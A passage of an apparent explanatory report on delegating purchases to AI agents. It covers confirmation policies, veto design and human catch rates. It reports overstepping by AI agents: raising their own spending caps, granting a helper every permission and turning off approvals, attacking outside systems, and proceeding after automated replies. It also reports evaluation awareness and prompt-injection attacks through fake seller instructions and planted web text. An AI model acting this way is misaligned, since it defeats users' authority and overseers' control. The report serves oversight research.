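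Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it in some conditions. GPT-4.1 did best, but in the contractor market it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3% of the time. Taking the first offer costs the user nothing if the offers are all alike, so these figures don't measure how much money the habit wastes.

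Another experiment comes closer to measuring the loss. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 and measured the customers' gain, which is the value of suitable orders minus the price paid. The gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early, and accepted them.

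Some models did worse when sellers were dishonest. The researchers added false awards, invented reviews or text posing as system instructions to some businesses' descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business with the fake instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. When the researchers read through seven trials with another open model, Qwen3-14b, they found that it made excessive purchases and had no criteria for choosing. A user could guard against excessive purchases by limiting the number of orders.

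### How often assistants ask first

Asking before acting is supposed to catch what the other limits miss. When OpenAI launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of the standing instructions behind this rule, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. The instructions told the model to seek confirmation before the last step of any task with effects outside the conversation, but not before intermediate steps such as putting goods in a cart. The model therefore had to recognize for itself when it had reached a step that needed approval.

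The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on Operator, found that the assistant asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it, across 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action. At that rate, a user who gave it ten tasks that called for confirmation would have had about a 57% chance that it failed to ask at least once, if the omissions were independent (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57).

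OpenAI also tested the model without its safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 harmful mistakes, and users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious. They included an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

According to OpenAI, confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That seems optimistic, because if Operator asks for confirmation before 92% of its mistakes, users would have to catch about 98% of those to prevent 90% overall (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). A later section covers how many they do catch.

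The rule also failed in at least one real purchase. In 2025, The Washington Post described Operator buying eggs without asking for confirmation. One case can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Operator would fail this way in a minority of tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives newer figures for the company's flagship model, released in September 2026, and for three models of the preceding GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI tested them in realistic email, messaging, sales and browsing software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The rates below are for unauthorized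 transactions.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy did about as well as Astra without it, so on this measure clear instructions about when to ask helped nearly as much as a new generation of model. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3%. The tasks were very difficult, so the rate should be lower for ordinary shoppers. The 4.3% can't be compared directly with Operator's 92%, because OpenAI counted questions in the earlier test and bad outcomes in the later one.

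OpenAI reported these results for its own products, and its table does not give the number of runs. In their review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai list incomplete denominators and a lack of independent replication among the typical weaknesses of such vendor reports. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests later in September, so the launch figures for Astra are not final.

An assistant can also ask too often. A model that requested approval before every click would never miss a necessary confirmation, but it would be almost useless. OpenAI warns developers that Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and that it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

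### Keeping to the authorized task

Spending limits are only one part of what a user authorizes. An assistant's authorized scope is the set of actions and systems that its task permits. Developers have tested whether assistants stay within that scope most thoroughly in programming and computer security. These tests show what a model does when a limit keeps it from finishing a task, though they don't involve purchases.

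OpenAI tested how models doing office work respond to a barrier, such as being refused access. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the other safeguards that might have stopped the models. In a related test, a second AI system refused a command and told the model not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around this explicit veto in 5% of runs, usually by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did. OpenAI created both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned the answers.

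OpenAI added a harder test after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security exercise. It gave models extremely difficult security problems and checked whether they attacked systems outside the task instead. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. (OpenAI gives a figure of 48% for Sol in its launch announcement.)

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found more violations in its own simulated security tasks. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. This is the clearest measurement of how much stating a limit reduces violations.

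The institute also observed that Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). In some of those cases, its written reasoning showed it had recognized the replies as automated. A test that checked only whether Astra asked would have given it credit, even though nobody had given permission.

Such failures seem much rarer in ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past use and had each model produce the next turn, with simulated tools. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra, or about 1 in 1,600, and 73 for Sol. In one of the 34, which bears directly on the veto, an employee asked for a helper program that would run every hour and repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every permission available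 in the connected systems, turned off the requirement to approve each action, and set it running.

OpenAI attributes many of these problems to the model's tendencies to push to finish a task and to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The second tendency is the opposite of the rule suggested earlier for the purchasing manager, whose assistant had no authority to accept any term she had not mentioned.

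Astra's good results may also have come partly from recognizing that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41.1% of its samples at a high reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. But if Astra attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the institute's 12% would overstate the danger in real use.

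Progress in one model does not guarantee the same in the next, so anyone who has come to trust an assistant should be wary of assuming that it will behave the same way after an update. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

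### Limits outside the assistant's reach

Instructed limits also have to hold when someone tries to get the assistant to break them. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 prompt-injection attacks, some aimed at unauthorized payments. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, compared with 27.0% with Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who sends the same message to thousands of assistants needs only a few successes.

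Assistants sometimes exceed their limits even when no attacker is involved. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026) reported that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap on a commercial wallet in at least one of 20 runs. Designers must therefore keep both the limit and the power to approve changes to it outside the assistant's control. A cap that the assistant can edit is only an instruction, and the user has no veto if the assistant can give approval on their behalf.

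A properly enforced limit would have prevented every budget violation in the bargaining simulation, because a few lines of ordinary code can detect an agreed price above the stored budget before any money moves. The same code would still have allowed the $1,150 laptop.

Payment systems can also enforce the duty to ask. If a wallet releases no money until the user approves, the payment waits even when the model fails to recognize that it should stop. But promises often pass through no such checkpoint, because an ordinary email account sends a message without checking what it commits the user to. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Sol sent unauthorized messages to outsiders at a rate of 8.4% even with the confirmation policy, and Astra at 1.4%. An email system could hold every outgoing message for approval, but then the user would have to read them all.

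## How a veto over proposals is built

Designers of a veto first decide which proposals reach the user. They then decide what she sees, how long she has to answer, what her silence means, whether she can change a proposal, and what happens if she refuses it.

### What triggers a review

Some assistants act without asking for approval, as long as they stay within preset limits. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes agents that book flights, renew subscriptions and buy gifts without anyone reviewing each transaction. ChatGPT Wallet, by contrast, asks before every purchase. Designs between these two have to sort actions by risk.

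*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to sort actions by whether they need approval. It presents a Microsoft research prototype in which a lead agent directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling a page is never irreversible and needs no approval, while uploading a file always is, so the software stops until the user approves. Clicking a button could be either, since it might open a menu or buy a ticket. For such actions, a language model determines whether approval is needed, and it can be wrong, much as Operator was when it bought eggs without confirmation. A list of permitted websites is a firmer trigger, because the agent needs approval to visit any site not on it.

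Twelve people who tried Magentic-UI for an hour disagreed about which actions should need their approval. Six thought that adding goods to a cart did not need it, while two wanted more approval requests than were strictly necessary. Those who discussed riskier actions, such as paying, sending emails or subscribing, wanted to approve them first.

The Legal Context Protocol applies a similar idea to business contracts. A seller publishes its terms in a standard file. Before using the agent's signing key, the buyer's software compares those terms with the buyer's policy. It then signs, declines or halts for review. The protocol's *Buyer Policy* suggests halting for any commitment above a set amount, any first deal with a counterparty, any unfamiliar jurisdiction or arbitration body, and anything else the agent flags as unusual. A sample policy from the protocol sets the amount at $10,000.

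This check uses structured data, such as the price and the jurisdiction, and ignores the wording of the contract. Instructions hidden in the contract are therefore unlikely to influence it, but the check can also miss a harmful clause. The supplier's demand for two years of exclusivity would trigger none of the suggested rules if the buyer already knew the firm and the price was under the cap, unless the agent flagged the clause.

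The published protocol requires the buyer's software to be able to halt a deal before signing, but it only advises on what should trigger a halt, and "a supervisor agent with greater authority" may give the approval. A company could therefore follow the protocol without any human seeing the deal. PYMNTS overstated the requirement when it reported that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off.

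### What the user sees, and what her silence means

Magentic-UI first shows the user a plan written as steps in ordinary language. On three of the four sets of test tasks, the typical plan had only two steps. Such a plan is easy to read, but each step can cover many clicks, so someone who approves "book the shuttle" has not approved a particular seat or price. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more in a step than its description implied.

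More detail does not always help. Some participants complained of wordy plans, and many found long histories of the agent's actions overwhelming. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that many people barely skim terms of service before they click to agree. A request for approval should probably start with whatever is most likely to change the user's answer. For the holiday, that would be the total price, the refund terms and anything she did not ask for.

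Magentic-UI does nothing until the user accepts the plan, so silence counts as refusal. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2005) describes how the British Parliament has used both this rule and its opposite for regulations made under powers it has delegated. Under the affirmative procedure, a form of prior approval, Parliament must explicitly approve a regulation. Under the negative procedure, a form of veto window, a regulation becomes law unless Parliament disapproves within 40 days.

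An assistant can safely treat silence as no when a missed message only means paying $30 extra for a flight tomorrow. A veto window, where the assistant goes ahead unless the user objects in time, may be better if a basement could flood because nobody approved the plumber. The window also has to include time when the user can respond. Six hours is generous if the window opens at noon, but the user would probably sleep through one that opens at midnight.

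### Refusing, editing and interrupting

A Magentic-UI user can edit the plan directly or type the changes she wants. Seven of the twelve study participants edited plans before the work began, usually to add personal preferences. When the software later needs approval for a single action, the user can only approve or disapprove it, and four participants wanted a third option. A user who disapproves an action shows that something is wrong but can't use that choice to explain what the assistant should do instead.

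Three participants were disappointed that the agent had not adopted their edits to the plan, and three found it excessive to approve a revised plan that they had just asked for. That second approval is irritating, but it lets the user check whether the revised plan matches what she asked for.

A Magentic-UI user can also pause the agent at any time and take over its browser. In the researchers' example, an employee has Magentic-UI book her shuttle to work. She corrects the pick-up spot in the plan, interrupts the agent to choose a different seat, and approves the booking at the end. CowPilot, another research system, lets people pause and resume a web agent but not approve its plans or individual actions, so they have to notice mistakes as they happen. Several people in the Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time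 "defeats the whole purpose".

| Form of veto | What the user judges | If she does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One step, just before it happens | The step does not happen | Many requests |
| Approval of a whole plan | The intended steps, before work starts | Work does not start | Prices and surprises are still unknown |
| Veto window | One proposal, before a deadline | The proposal takes effect | She may miss the message |
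| Power to interrupt | Work in progress | Work continues | She has to be watching |

Like a spending cap, each form of veto fails if the assistant can override it. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, and none succeeded with its normal protections on. When they switched the protections off, text planted on a web page could get the agent to log in to its own control screen and approve its own actions.

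### When a question is worth asking

Each question takes some of the user's time, may annoy her, and can delay a deal until it is no longer available. Let k be the total loss from interrupting her, p the chance that a proposal is bad, L the loss she would avoid by rejecting a bad one, and c the catch rate.

If the assistant goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user still misses a share 1 − c of the bad proposals, so the expected cost is p × (1 − c) × L, plus k. Asking is cheaper when

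p × c × L > k.

Suppose that 2% of proposals are bad, that each bad one costs the user $200, and that asking her about a proposal takes two minutes of her time, worth $1 at $30 an hour. Without questions, she loses an average of $4 per proposal. Asking reduces that loss by the share of bad proposals she catches, so it is worth $1 only if she catches more than 25% of them.

L is often much smaller than the price. If she can return $200 shoes for $8 in postage, then L is $8, and even a perfect reviewer would save only 16 cents per question. So it makes sense for Magentic-UI to sort actions by whether they are reversible.

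The Legal Context Protocol's triggers fit the same rule. A spending threshold selects proposals with a large possible loss (L), and a halt for new counterparties selects those with a high chance of being bad (p). With a catch rate of 60% and a 2% chance of a bad proposal, asking is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $83. If 10% of proposals from unknown sellers are bad, asking is worthwhile from about $17.

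The simple rule leaves out good proposals that the user rejects by mistake. If she rejects 2% of the good ones, and each would have been worth $20 to her, this adds about 39 cents to the cost of every question, and the catch rate has to exceed about 35% instead of 25%. Grouping questions lowers the required catch rate. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study preferred to get several questions at once. If five questions together cost the user only $2, and she reads the fifth as carefully as the first, each is worth asking at a catch rate above 10%.

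A low catch rate is a reason to ask the user less often. At a catch rate of 20%, the questions in this example cost her more than they save, so she needs some other protection, such as a tighter bound or a refundable fare. The catch rate may also fall as the number of questions rises. The next section covers how many bad proposals people catch in practice.

Designers rarely know these numbers. Mozannar and colleagues found no clear signal of the right time to interrupt, and wrote Magentic-UI's instructions on when to ask for help after trying out the system informally. They also tested it with a second language model playing a user with extra information about each task. The agent asked this simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks, yet the share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. Some of that gain came from the simulated user supplying the final answer, which it did in 18%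 of tasks. Still, a question can give the assistant knowledge it lacks, and the rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only the bad proposals that a question stops.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule compares asking with going ahead, but an assistant can also drop the idea. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) includes all three choices. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read the email a user had opened in Microsoft Outlook and could schedule any meeting it mentioned. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, using a model trained on about 1,000 messages. It then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected value.

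An assistant that can do nothing, ask the user, or buy without asking needs two thresholds to choose between them. Suppose the user gains $20 from a purchase she wants and loses $200 from one she does not, and each question costs her $1. If she always answers correctly, the assistant should do nothing when the chance that she wants the purchase is below 5%, ask when it is between 5% and 99.5%, and buy without asking above that. If she catches only 60% of unwanted purchases, the assistant should ask only between 81% and about 99.2%. At 50%, for example, it should ask a user who always answers correctly, but it should not suggest the purchase to the less careful user, because she might approve something she does not want.

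Horvitz let the costs vary with the situation. Unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, and LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email than with a short one. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew without scheduling anything. Users could also set both thresholds themselves, which might have satisfied the people who disagreed about Magentic-UI's requests. A mistaken calendar entry is easy to delete, however, so LookOut could make errors that would be unacceptable in a shopping assistant.

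### What a veto protects in theory

Even for a user who notices everything, a veto ensures only that she ends up no worse off than with the fallback. It may not get her anything better, because somebody else decides what to propose.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. In the model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure. Voters can approve it or accept a fallback that the law has already fixed.

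The same reasoning applies to one user and an assistant whose aims differ from hers. Suppose the assistant earns commission on phone plans. The user's ideal is to spend $40 a month, the assistant's ideal is $100, and if she rejects its proposal she has no plan and spends $0. She prefers whichever amount is closer to $40. Having no plan and having an $80 plan are both $40 away from her ideal, so she accepts anything up to $80. The assistant therefore proposes $80, which leaves her no better off than having no plan.

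Now suppose a basic $30 plan continues if she refuses. That is $10 from her ideal, so she rejects anything above $50. In general, if the fallback f is less than $40, the most she will accept is 80 − f. The better fallback saves her $30 a month, although her veto is unchanged.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". When every tax needs approval, a refusal leaves the school with nothing, and the official can use that threat to pass a large budget. Similarly, the phone user may do better if she lets her assistant renew the $30 plan without asking. This bounded delegation strengthens her veto over more expensive plans.

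The model assumes that the proposer knows what the other side wants and makes only one offer. The phone user also has to understand the offer. Lupia (1992) showed that under some conditions, voters who are even slightly uncertain have to choose between the status quo and the proposer's favourite option, which for the phone user would be the $100 plan. An assistant that shared the user's aims would propose $40.

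If an assistant can make another offer after a person refuses one, the refusal gives it information about what the person wants. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that the proposer may have to moderate later offers, but that repeated offers may also help it find out how much different people will accept.

### A veto that works as well as the best cap

With a suitable fallback, a veto can do as well as the best possible bound. Mylovanov proved this for a wide range of cases, and the earlier spending cap example shows how it works. In that example, the right amount to spend could be anything from $0 to $1,000. Only the assistant knew this amount, and it always wanted to spend $200 more than that. The best cap was $800.

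Now replace the cap with a veto, and suppose that if the user refuses a proposal, the assistant spends $800.

1. When the right amount is $400, the assistant proposes $600. The user knows about its $200 bias, so she works out that the right amount is $400. Approving means spending $200 too much, but refusing would mean spending $400 too much. She approves.
2. When the right amount is $700, the assistant would like to spend $900. It expects her to reject anything above $800, so it proposes $800.

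Every purchase comes out exactly as it would under the cap.

Saying no leads to an $800 purchase, strange as that seems, because a fallback of $0 would tempt the user to reject proposals that are only somewhat too high. If the assistant proposed $300, she would work out that the right amount was $100 and refuse, since $0 is closer to $100 than $300 is. The assistant would then have a reason to inflate small requests, and she could no longer tell how much was right.

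In this example, the user would do better letting the assistant spend freely than keeping a veto with a fallback of $0. Mylovanov takes this comparison from the economist Wouter Dessein. Full freedom is better than the veto whenever the assistant's bias is no more than a third of the distance from the fallback to the top of the range. Here a third of that distance is $333, and the bias is $200.

Mylovanov's result depends on several conditions:

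- The assistant may not be biased upward on small tasks and downward on large ones. An assistant that overspent on lunches and underspent on hotels would not qualify.
- The user has to choose the fallback in advance and keep to it.
- The bound that the veto replaces may not involve chance, such as a rule that permits a purchase half the time.
- Both sides have to expect the same pattern of behaviour. If the user took a $900 proposal as a sign that $900 was the right amount, she would approve it, and the assistant would have no reason to stop at $800.

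The user in the model also knows the size of the bias and draws the right conclusion from every proposal, which would be hard for someone approving a purchase on her phone. But a veto has a practical advantage over a bound, because she has to specify only the fallback instead of everything the assistant may do. Mylovanov quotes US Supreme Court Justice Byron White, who made a similar argument in 1983. White wrote that without a veto, Congress would have to write laws covering "endless special circumstances" or give up its power to the agencies.

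### Options, edits and fallbacks

These models give reasons for some changes to the usual screen with one proposal and two buttons. The simplest change is to show several options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who does not know what the other side will reject. If a veto is likely enough, the proposer does best by offering everything between the fallback and its ideal outcome. The phone user could then choose the $40 plan, even though the assistant would prefer to sell her the $100 one.

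The proposer has less reason to be generous when it expects the user to agree with it, and Kartik and colleagues found that it then offers less choice. A user who tells an assistant that she usually buys expensive plans may therefore stop seeing the cheap ones. A designer can guard against this by requiring the assistant to always include the cheapest option that meets her conditions. Without such a rule, the assistant could offer her three plans that barely differ in price, at $75, $78 and $80.

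Edits are useful when the user knows something that the assistant does not, such as which neighbourhood she likes or that her dates have changed. But letting her edit the amount can distort the proposals. If the user in Mylovanov's example could replace a $600 proposal with any figure she liked, she would change it to $400. An assistant that expected this would pad its proposals, and she would learn less from them. Mylovanov shows that the best outcome is then possible only if she gives up nearly all freedom to substitute her own figure. This result assumes an assistant that plans ahead in its own interest. If an assistant has simply made a mistake about the price, she has no reason to avoid correcting it. But if she cuts every proposal by a third, she should probably set a lower cap.

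The two theories seem to give opposite advice about the fallback. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the user knows what she wants, so the best fallback is as close to that as possible. In Mylovanov's, only the assistant knows the right amount, so the fallback has to discourage her from overruling it too often. Most shoppers are probably closer to the first case. They have a fair idea of what they want to pay and would be shocked if pressing "no" cost them $800.

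The holiday user could improve her fallback by first reserving an acceptable room with free cancellation. If she then rejects the assistant's proposal, she still has somewhere to stay. But if free cancellation ends on Thursday and the proposal arrives on Friday, she can't accept it without paying for two rooms.

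## Whether people reject the proposals they should reject

A well-chosen fallback protects the user only if she refuses bad proposals. In most of the theories above she does, because she understands what the assistant offers and why. Real users are often busy, tired or too trusting, and researchers have begun to measure how many bad proposals they miss.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Developers can easily count how often users click "approve", but can learn little from that count about how carefully users read the requests. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A user who rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless ones she is unsure about, has the same 97% approval rate as a user who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves every dangerous one.

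The catch rate distinguishes the careful user from the careless one, since it is 100% for the first and zero for the second. It has to be read alongside the rate of wrongly refused proposals, because anyone can reach a perfect catch rate by refusing everything. Both rates may change over a long session. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests, may barely change the approval rate. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a user who stops catching them altogether raises her approval rate by at most one percentage point.

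### What Claude Code users approve

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. In its manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rise could mean that users became careless or that Claude proposed fewer bad commands.

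Users' settings are better evidence that many do not want to review each step. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either switched off permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones.

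In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, as Blockchain News reports, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to be interrupting when needed instead of approving each action in advance, which makes sense, since someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt as well. But nobody checked whether they interrupted at the right moments, so neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how often users stop the actions they should.

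It is also unclear how much of this is trust. The study itself, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, copy at The Greek Courier), notes that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so some users may just be setting it to the level of independence they prefer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

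### A test with dangerous commands

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the work only as a coding study, and they worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

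The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Only six commands got past the automated reviewer and were stopped by a tester. The reviewer and testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the human veto added less than one percentage point. In the earlier example with a $1 question, asking was worthwhile only if the user caught more than 25% of bad proposals, and these testers caught less than that even at the start.

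There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to shopping. Anthropic published the study to justify a product change and cites no independent replication. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, though knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

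Commands are also harder to judge than a price such as "$2,900, non-refundable", which a traveller can understand as written. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Among the 290 reports the paper analyses, user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do, and some reports had both problems.

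### Purchases and everyday errands

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to the holiday user's situation. Yan recruited 113 US residents who did not work in software and had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, and included buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

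One group of 34 people had to approve every action. They refused 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and about 6% of the necessary ones. Twelve accepted the insurance, 11 accepted the lounge pass, and 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted everything outside the assigned task as overreach, but a traveller might be glad of the call. If the call is excluded, the group refused about 68% of the unrequested actions. Some participants may also have wanted the insurance, and none was spending real money.

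*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study using websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and buried terms. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could let the recording play, pause it, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 tricks, but their table shows improvement on 10, no change on four and worse results on two. The share of people who avoided a pre-ticked box rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising Operator. Only a third of supervisors avoided buried terms. Each percentage is based on about 11 people. The results compare supervisors with people working alone, so they do not show how much the supervisors added to what Operator would have done by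 itself.

Supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. They also looked at less of the page. One participant said of the product the agent chose, "I did not even see other ones."

### Checking without finding the mistake

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence, can affect even the first request a person reviews, whereas approval fatigue builds up over many. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias in people using Magentic-UI, the research prototype that asks users to approve plans and risky actions. One participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, when the cart held only two. In a second study, people often accepted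 wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

People can also check a lot and still miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the built-in checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

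Participants had made at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often the check could not have revealed the mistake. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases participants produced evidence of the mistake and misread it. Those who missed a mistake usually felt sure of their judgment, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is rejecting the proposals she should.

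An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure is based on only six people. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the gain, and users of real assistants rarely get feedback on the mistakes they miss.

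*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs for an approval screen with 80 volunteers. The table includes only the plainest of these screens and, from Yan's study, only the participants who approved every action.

| Study | Bad proposals shown | Catch rate | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
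| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden mistakes in 2 of 6 tasks, visible ones in 2 more | 39% (hidden mistakes fixed) | Not measured |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

People caught the smallest share of bad proposals in the study where bad proposals were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause. But users have little reason to keep checking an assistant that is nearly always right, so the higher catch rates probably overstate how often people catch bad proposals in ordinary use.

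Ben Green described the general problem before such assistants existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt flawed systems. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. His cases mostly involve officials reviewing decisions about other people, whereas the holiday user will lose her own money if she misses something. That should make her more careful, but the experiments above do not test this, because their participants had nothing of their own at stake.

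### Fewer and larger decisions

If people tire of requests, the obvious remedy is to make fewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two common ways to do this: approving a whole plan and giving permission for an entire session. Permission for a session reduces interruptions because the person gives up the veto until the session ends.

Yan tested whether people judge requests better when they get fewer of them. For a second group, of 44 people, a language model cut the requests from 18 to 10 by letting eight routine actions through. The user still had to decide on all seven unrequested actions. This group refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the group asked about all 18 actions. The session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter, so fewer requests could still help over a working day.

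A third group, of 35 people, first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Only 97 of the group's 245 unrequested actions (40%) were stopped. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Yan could not establish why they approved so many; perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already taken precautions. The difference from the first group was statistically reliable, but the difference from the second was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. An "ask" rule does not itself limit what the assistant can do, because it leaves every decision to the person's veto.

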